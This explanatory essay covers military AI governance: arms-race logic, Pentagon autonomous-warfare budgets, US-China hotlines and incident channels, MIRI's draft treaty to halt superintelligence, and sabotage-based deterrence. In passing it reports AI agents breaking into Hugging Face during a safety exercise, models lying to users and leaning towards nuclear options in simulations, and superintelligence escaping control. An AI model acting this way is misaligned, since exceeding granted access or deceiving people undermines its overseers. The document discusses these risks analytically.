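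Governments may also knowingly accept some risk of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control would build it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to military leaders who give weapons more autonomy, and cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy went ahead with the confrontation although he reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

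### What governments are building

The clearest recent sign of American intentions is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or by task. The last new one was Space Command in 2019. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as well as direct its use (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later Hegseth said that each armed service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

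The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, reports the contents of a one-page memo that the team's leaders issued on 30 November. They plan to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress is slow, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the Pentagon seems to expect to go ahead in some form whether or not Congress acts in time.

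For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 237 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all of the department's work on unmanned systems for the first time, which means much of the increase may be spending that was previously budgeted elsewhere. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money, which covers training, maintenance and spare parts as well as new drones.

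The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon wanted to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and had asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Within hours of US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's speech to American troops, China's state news agency, Xinhua, repeated the report in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), where Chinese planners could read it.

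It isn't clear that Congress would slow military AI programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its spending plan. The committee recommends almost $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, across areas including munitions, shipbuilding and drones. It criticises the Pentagon's approach on the grounds that one-time infusions of cash won't be enough.

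Other countries publish less, and the sums below measure different things.

China's defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion, but China publishes no figure for military AI spending. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is almost certainly too low now.

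In January 2024 Russia announced that a national drone programme would receive 696 billion roubles (then about $7.7 billion) by 2030. The programme is nominally civilian, but drone technology also has military uses. In November 2025 a Russian officer said that the army had formed a separate branch for unmanned systems.

Ukraine had created such a branch in 2024. In March 2025 its defence ministry said it would buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias (about $2.6 billion). A person steers most drones of this type by video, so only an unknown fraction of the money went on AI.

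Israel's defence ministry set up an administration for AI and autonomy in January 2025. That December, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the country would spend 350 billion shekels, about $110 billion, over ten years to make its arms industry more independent. That sum covers arms of every kind, not only those that use AI.

These programmes partly support the prediction, since all five governments were expanding their work on drones or military AI during the talks in Geneva, and two of them were fighting each other. But the sums don't show how much autonomy the weapons will have. Fox News notes that coordinating large swarms fully autonomously remains a technical challenge, especially where the enemy disrupts communications.

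### Whether this is an arms race

Several scholars think the term "arms race" exaggerates what is happening between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States doesn't always act as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. In *Against racing to AGI*, two of the same scholars also doubt that such a race has begun.

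Others think the arms-race story benefits the people who promote it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the US-China race began as a fiction, that the idea circulates almost entirely in the West, and that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. On this account, the real race is between mostly American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians and executives use the phrase "arms race" to resist regulation at home, and that it reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". The paper concentrates on the United States but finds the same framing in China.

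Defenders of the prediction can fairly reply that nearly all of this evidence concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental tasks. A government may have no interest in building such a system first and still want drones that can find tanks. Doubts about whether China is racing towards superintelligence are therefore weak evidence about its plans for drone swarms. The prediction also doesn't depend on a race, because a security dilemma requires only two governments that can't be sure of each other's intentions.

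Even for drones, "arms race" describes some rivalries better than others. It fits Russia and Ukraine, which copy and counter each other's drones month by month. The American build-up responds at least as much to other countries' wars, and to Iranian drones that force American and allied defences to fire expensive interceptors at cheap targets, as it does to rivalry with China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave those other motives in place, so restraint is, if anything, harder than the two-player game suggests.

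### Weapons that states give up

States do sometimes forgo weapons, which is the most direct objection to the prediction. Many have accepted the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers, and most have given up chemical and biological arms. A theory that fear of a rival always leads states to arm can't explain these cases.

The usual reply is that states give up weapons they don't much need. By that standard, states seem unlikely to give up autonomous weapons, which armies find useful and expect to become more useful. But the reply risks becoming circular if the only evidence that a state didn't need a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. To test the claim fairly, its defenders would have to say in advance which AI weapons states could do without.

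Several governments have given assurances that people will stay in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. These assurances fit the second version of the game well, since a false launch could destroy the state that automated the decision, and a country whose submarines can retaliate later may gain little from deciding faster. But Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate part of the launch decision, and a weaker state that fears losing its arsenal in a surprise attack might want something similar.

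The prediction is also about building weapons, and it is a much weaker guide to how armies will use them. A government may be unwilling to fall behind in swarm technology but willing to keep swarms out of cities, because it would still have its arsenal if a rival broke the rule. Someone who accepts the whole case could therefore still support the ICRC's limits on where and when autonomous weapons may attack. The case is a much stronger objection to bans on development or possession.

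### A prediction that can bring itself about

In the trust dilemma, a state builds because it expects its rival to build. Anyone who persuades governments that military AI is unstoppable therefore lowers the probability *p* in the calculation above, and may help push them from mutual restraint to mutual building. Rendall and colleagues make this point about superintelligence, arguing that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. They compare technology companies' lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats.

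Defenders of this view answer that talk of an arms race matters only if states are in a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if it expected its rivals to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state builds regardless of what it expects its rivals to do, so such talk changes nothing. The defenders would add that Ukraine began work on autonomous drones because of Russian jamming, not talk of an arms race, and that a government that held back to see whether its rival would follow might lose if the rival did not.

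That last reply is persuasive for countries at war, but less so for the United States and China. They are at peace with each other, their nuclear arsenals protect them against most surprises, and falling a year behind on one type of drone would be unlikely to end either country's independence. They can therefore risk proposing a limit on something small to find out which game they are in. The defenders' strongest evidence comes from the battlefield in Ukraine, where neither side has been able to take that risk.

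## The case for narrow agreements and voluntary rules

Some officials and scholars accept most of the pessimists' case but still think rivals can agree on small things. They don't expect the United States or China to give up a weapon that the other may be building, but they think both might take steps that require little sacrifice and make an accidental war less likely, such as setting up a hotline, warning each other when an AI system goes wrong, and keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

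Small steps are easier because a state risks little by taking them first. A state that scraps its autonomous drones may lose a war if its rival secretly keeps some, but staffing a hotline that the rival never calls costs only a few salaries.

War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, argues that great powers probably won't accept much more than narrow agreements and voluntary rules at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Governments are also reluctant to accept limits while they can't tell how large a military advantage AI will bring. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the US-China summit in September 2026 may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

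There is some evidence that such accidents can happen. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. Outsiders can't easily judge how near the two countries came to fighting. The same article cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

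### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good model of a confidence-building measure because it changed how the two navies behaved near each other without limiting their ships or weapons.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and practised attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who saw an aircraft diving towards his ship couldn't be sure it was a drill, and he had seconds to decide whether to shoot.

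Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations, and a ship shadowing another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They used agreed signals to announce manoeuvres, and each side gave notice, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that would endanger shipping or aircraft. The navies complained about incidents through their attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review the rules.

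The agreement was legally binding, unlike most confidence-building measures, but either side could leave on six months' notice. It set no minimum distance between ships and no limit on how many either side built. It worked by making each side's behaviour easier to interpret. Once both navies had promised not to aim guns at each other, ordinary encounters gave a captain less reason for alarm, and he had more cause to worry if he saw guns turn towards him.

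Serious incidents became rarer afterwards. Relations between the two governments were also improving at the time, so it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed. It didn't prevent deliberate clashes. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The American experience with China is less encouraging. The two countries adopted similar but non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014, and four years later a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. Rules like these help less when one navy wants the other to fear a collision than when both want to avoid one.

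Governments could copy the 1972 model quite closely for robot boats and drones. They could agree, for instance, that an uncrewed boat must keep a mile away from crewed warships, or show a particular light when nobody is steering it. Lookouts on the other side could see whether it followed these rules without anyone inspecting its software. But most current proposals concern computer networks, where lookouts could see much less.

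### The proposals for AI

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published two of the more specific sets of proposals shortly before the September summit. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

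Sisson would let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These rules are much narrower than the treaty the ICRC wants, and would let an army keep all its drones and targeting software.

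Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone knew what had happened. With a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

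A call calms a crisis only if the other side believes it. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a nuclear command network and put the chance that China sent it deliberately at 30%. Chinese officials then call to say it was an accident. If they would say so whether or not it was true, the chance stays at 30%. If they would always call after a real accident but would make the same call after only one in five deliberate attacks, the chance falls to about 8% (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70)). The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a caller should offer something that is hard to fake, such as logs or proof that the agent has been shut down.

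A hotline also requires someone to answer it. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In the crises Sisson and Jiang describe, leaders might have minutes. A hotline would help in such a crisis only if the officers on duty already had permission to send at least a holding message.

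Incident notification can work more slowly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. This has already happened within one country, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026.

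Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold for reporting, set at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give both sides practice, but each report might expose a weakness that the other could exploit. Company reporting also might not cover accidents inside military laboratories, which are probably the ones a defence ministry would most want to hide.

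Jiang proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" to stop the two governments from using the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The CCW talks have made little progress on that phrase, but two countries could start with a list of cases. For example, they might agree on whether a commander who approves a list of 300 targets at once has exercised control over each strike.

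Human control of nuclear use is the easiest of these measures for both sides to accept, and members of Congress have proposed writing a similar rule into American law. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. War on the Rocks warns that AI used for early warning could distort a leader's picture of an incoming attack. If a president ordered a launch because software wrongly reported missiles in the air, the decision would still literally be under human control.

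### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Other governments have tried to agree on voluntary rules that any state can adopt. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea in February 2023. An American official, Bonnie Jenkins, announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there.

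Governments that endorse the declaration agree that armed forces should review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test the systems, and train people not to trust them too much. Engineers should also make sure people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that line before relaunching the declaration in November 2023. By late November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

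A careful army would follow most of the declaration's rules anyway, which helps explain why so many governments signed it. Even so, armies may not follow them in a fast war. If American staff relied too heavily on Maven before the Minab strike, as officials told Bloomberg, the United States fell short of the rule on trusting software in a declaration it wrote itself.

The REAIM summits produced their own, separate texts.

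| Summit | What governments promised | Who endorsed it | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | To develop and use military AI responsibly and in line with international law | 57 states, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Risk assessments, human control, confidence-building measures, and human involvement in nuclear use | About 60 states, including the United States | China and roughly 30 other governments that attended |
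| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training | 35 of the 85 states that attended | The United States, China and most of the others |

The texts became more specific over time, so the numbers don't measure support for the same thing. But the trend is evidence against the idea that rivals will sign almost anything that doesn't bind them. At the 2026 summit the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. That is the usual argument against treaties, but states seem to have declined to sign a non-binding text for the same reason.

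China's behaviour in 2024 suggests that the format of an agreement matters too. China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which included a provision on human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden. The great powers may be more willing to make small promises to each other than to join a text that dozens of smaller states helped write.

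### The talks between the United States and China

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In Lima in November 2024 the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has called it an important point of convergence, though she also sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

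Fudan University (2026) credits Donald Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the United States and China. But the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, calls the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said that month that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. Officials had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only in that setting.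 Trade officials are an odd choice if the aim is to prevent military accidents, especially as China's foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms-control department.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The quoted passages don't explain what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something being established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to share methods for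 testing advanced models before release.

It isn't clear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November, as both governments had promised. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that this meeting would be the promised "exchange", in which case the governments kept their promise. But by early December, neither appears to have announced a separate session between officials or any further detail about the channel.

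The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. Xi's public words are compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

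The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the understanding in different ways. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out the drone described earlier that hunts air-defence vehicles with its radio silent, unless the officer who programmed the search counts as involved. He also said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. That would restrict almost nothing, because a general could order an offensive and then leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

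Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding but wants such limits spelled out. He told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He fears that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to people, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

### Whether small steps restrain anything

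Critics are right that none of this restrains a military AI programme. Even War on the Rocks, which favours confidence-building measures, says the September agreements would not slow AI development in either country or alter the balance between them. Before the summit, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command less than a week after the summit.

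The complaint that nobody can check compliance applies to only some of these measures. A hotline needs no inspectors, because each side can test whether the other answers. A promise to report accidents is harder to check, since a government can keep quiet about one that nobody else noticed. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is harder still to check, because the evidence is inside command posts and software. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, the 1972 agreement avoided this problem by regulating things that both crews could see.

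Supporters reply that these measures are meant to prevent accidents, so it is unfair to judge them as failed arms control. The 1972 agreement didn't shrink the Soviet fleet, and nobody had expected it to. This is a good defence of hotlines and incident reports, but it limits what supporters can claim, because most of the harm from military AI so far has not come from misunderstandings between great powers. A working hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have protected the children at Minab, and it wouldn't affect how Russia and Ukraine use drones against each other.

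Confidence-building measures can also fail when states need them most. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a state's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning, but Russia's announcement came a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The article also concedes that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Leaders who can keep announcing new dialogues may feel less pressure to agree on anything harder.

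Some supporters hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. Sisson told VOA that even a modest result in November could be a foundation for later cooperation. The Cold War hotline led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, and the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013. But the first step took 24 years, and military AI is changing much faster.

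## The case for limiting the most advanced AI itself

Some researchers and campaigners think the most dangerous military AI programme would be an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that wanted military dominance might try to build AI that could outthink its rivals' scientists, hackers and generals. It could overwhelm those rivals if it succeeded, but if it lost control of the system, everyone might die, including its own citizens. On this view, treaties on weapons would do nothing to stop this race, even if they kept people in charge of every drone.

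The race could also be dangerous before anyone finished it. Rendall and colleagues warn that it would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted an international agreement to stop such a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control it in time. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to say why the model made a particular choice. Companies already struggle to stop their models from lying to users,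 and the group expects harder problems to appear only when models are so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

### The draft agreement

The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could be made safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. Its main limits apply to training and are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses.

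| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers submit their code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| New model, above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would begin at about a third of its scale. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. People could keep using these models, since developers have released many openly and can't recall them, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

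To prevent secret training, governments would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so secret training on a smaller cluster would be slow. The draft gives governments 120 days to bring the clusters into monitored sites, but according to an appendix, finding the smallest ones could take up to two years.

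The draft would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to monitor some of this work and ban the rest, along with teaching, funding or publishing it. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and think governments could keep track of many of the most important researchers.

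Countries that stayed out would struggle to get AI chips, because members would normally refuse to sell them chips or the machines that make them. If a member had credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, the member could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centres. Except in emergencies, it would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked.

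Smaller countries might object that the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. The council would also have to agree unanimously before inspectors visited a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies, whose work the draft agreement encourages.

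The group knows that governments won't sign this soon, so it sketches a hypothetical route to the agreement:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
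4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world builds superintelligence under continued supervision.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles part of step 2, but neither government appears to have presented it as a move towards limiting training.

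### What the draft would mean for armed forces

Armed forces would get no general exemption. A military data centre with enough AI chips would need monitoring like any other, although sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that rivals may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities. They hope insiders would report violations, and their proposal would require member states to give these whistleblowers asylum.

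The draft would barely affect weapons. Software that recognises vehicles for a drone takes far less training than a large language model, and would probably fall below the lowest threshold. An army could also keep using an existing model to help choose targets, because the draft restricts training new models, not running old ones. Even if governments had adopted it in 2025, the strike on the school at Minab could still have happened. Addressing both superintelligence and autonomous weapons would therefore require a separate agreement on weapons.

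### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Governments might also restrain one another without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals would have reason to do so whether they expected the state to control the system or lose control of it.

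*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right precautions could turn these threats into stable deterrence. The attacks might begin with covert interference in a rival's training run. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, also lists cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

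The threat of sabotage works only if a government tempted to race expects to be stopped or fears the consequences of the attempt. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to that government, holding back is worth 0, and being sabotaged is worth −*C*. Let *q* be the probability that a rival notices the project in time, decides to attack and succeeds. Racing is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − *Cq*, so the government holds back only if *q* is above 10/(10 + *C*). If sabotage merely destroys some chips and *C* is 2, *q* must be above 83%. If sabotage would start a war and *C* is 40, *q* need only be above 20%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an awkward trade-off, because the threat deters only if sabotage is very likely to work or would be disastrous to carry out.

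For *q* to be high, rivals must be able to see the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but not whether the centre is running a customer-service model or one that is learning to improve itself. A government might wait for better evidence and act too late, or act on suspicion and bomb an ordinary business.

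Threats of sabotage must also be credible, but engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists "superintelligence leads to world domination" as the first premise of the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). On that premise, rivals have a reason to attack, but the leading country also has a reason to risk an attack because it could gain so much.

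Finally, the fighting must stay limited. A strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the home territory of a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to overtake them. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly reply that, if governments would be tempted to attack anyway, threats that everyone understands are safer than improvised ones. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to hold back when its evidence is poor.

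The MIRI draft also relies on deterrence, which it describes as core to the agreement. The main difference from MAIM is that members would agree beforehand on a measurable limit and on when an attack must stop. Under MAIM, each government would largely judge for itself when a rival had gone too far.

### Whether governments would accept a halt

A halt and a system of sabotage threats both depend on governments taking superintelligence seriously. But leaders will accept a halt only if they think they might lose control of superintelligence themselves, whereas they could threaten sabotage just because they fear what a rival's project might do to them. That fear is probably easier to spread, but it also gives them a motive to race.

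Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough, and that governments could take the less demanding early steps before they were fully persuaded. Governments might also support a halt, they add, because it would help with other problems, including mass unemployment. These are reasons for a worried government to act, but they don't explain how governments would become worried. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Miotti (2026), urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot", though it may take a frightening accident to persuade them.

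The leading country would also give up the most. The group concedes that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the draft, but it estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. A six-month lead could matter enormously if superintelligence is close and the first country to build it can control it, but otherwise it matters little. An American president who trusts American companies to solve the control problem therefore has a coherent reason to refuse a halt, and the case for the draft depends on showing that this trust is misplaced.

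### How better algorithms erode compute caps

A cap on operations limits what AI can do only if engineers can't achieve more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for about 4.2 years, the number needed would fall a hundredfold, and a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ at the start.

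The draft's remedy is the ban on research. If the ban slowed the gains to 1.2-fold a year (an invented figure), the same erosion would take about 25 years. But a ban on research is harder to police than a ban on large data centres. The group admits that a few people with ordinary computers might work on alternatives to today's methods. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

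The international body running the agreement could lower the thresholds to keep up, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. The group doubts that such monitoring is possible and thinks it would be wrong anyway.

Existing models could also weaken the cap. The draft lets people run them because, in August 2025, they didn't seem capable of speeding up work on superintelligence by much. Once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, the group says, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. In November 2026 Wang warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, the draft is already becoming outdated.

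One alternative is to limit ability directly. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on "evolving limits" to how far superintelligence may exceed people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing these limits on several tests, including perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Better algorithms wouldn't erode such a limit, because they would lower the measured perplexity. But developers can measure a model's perplexity only after at least partly training it, and the MIRI group wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. A model's skill at predicting text may also be a poor guide to whether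 it could escape control.

### Whether enforcement could start a war

Both MIRI's draft and MAIM allow attacks on data centres if nothing else works. To contain the danger, the draft would require an attacking country to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The attacker could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. But the countries most likely to be attacked are those that never joined or have left, and they would have made no such promise.

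Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. As the group acknowledges, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The Iranian case also looks like a worse example of limited force now than it did when the group wrote, because the United States was at war with Iran eight months after the June strikes, though that war had other causes too.

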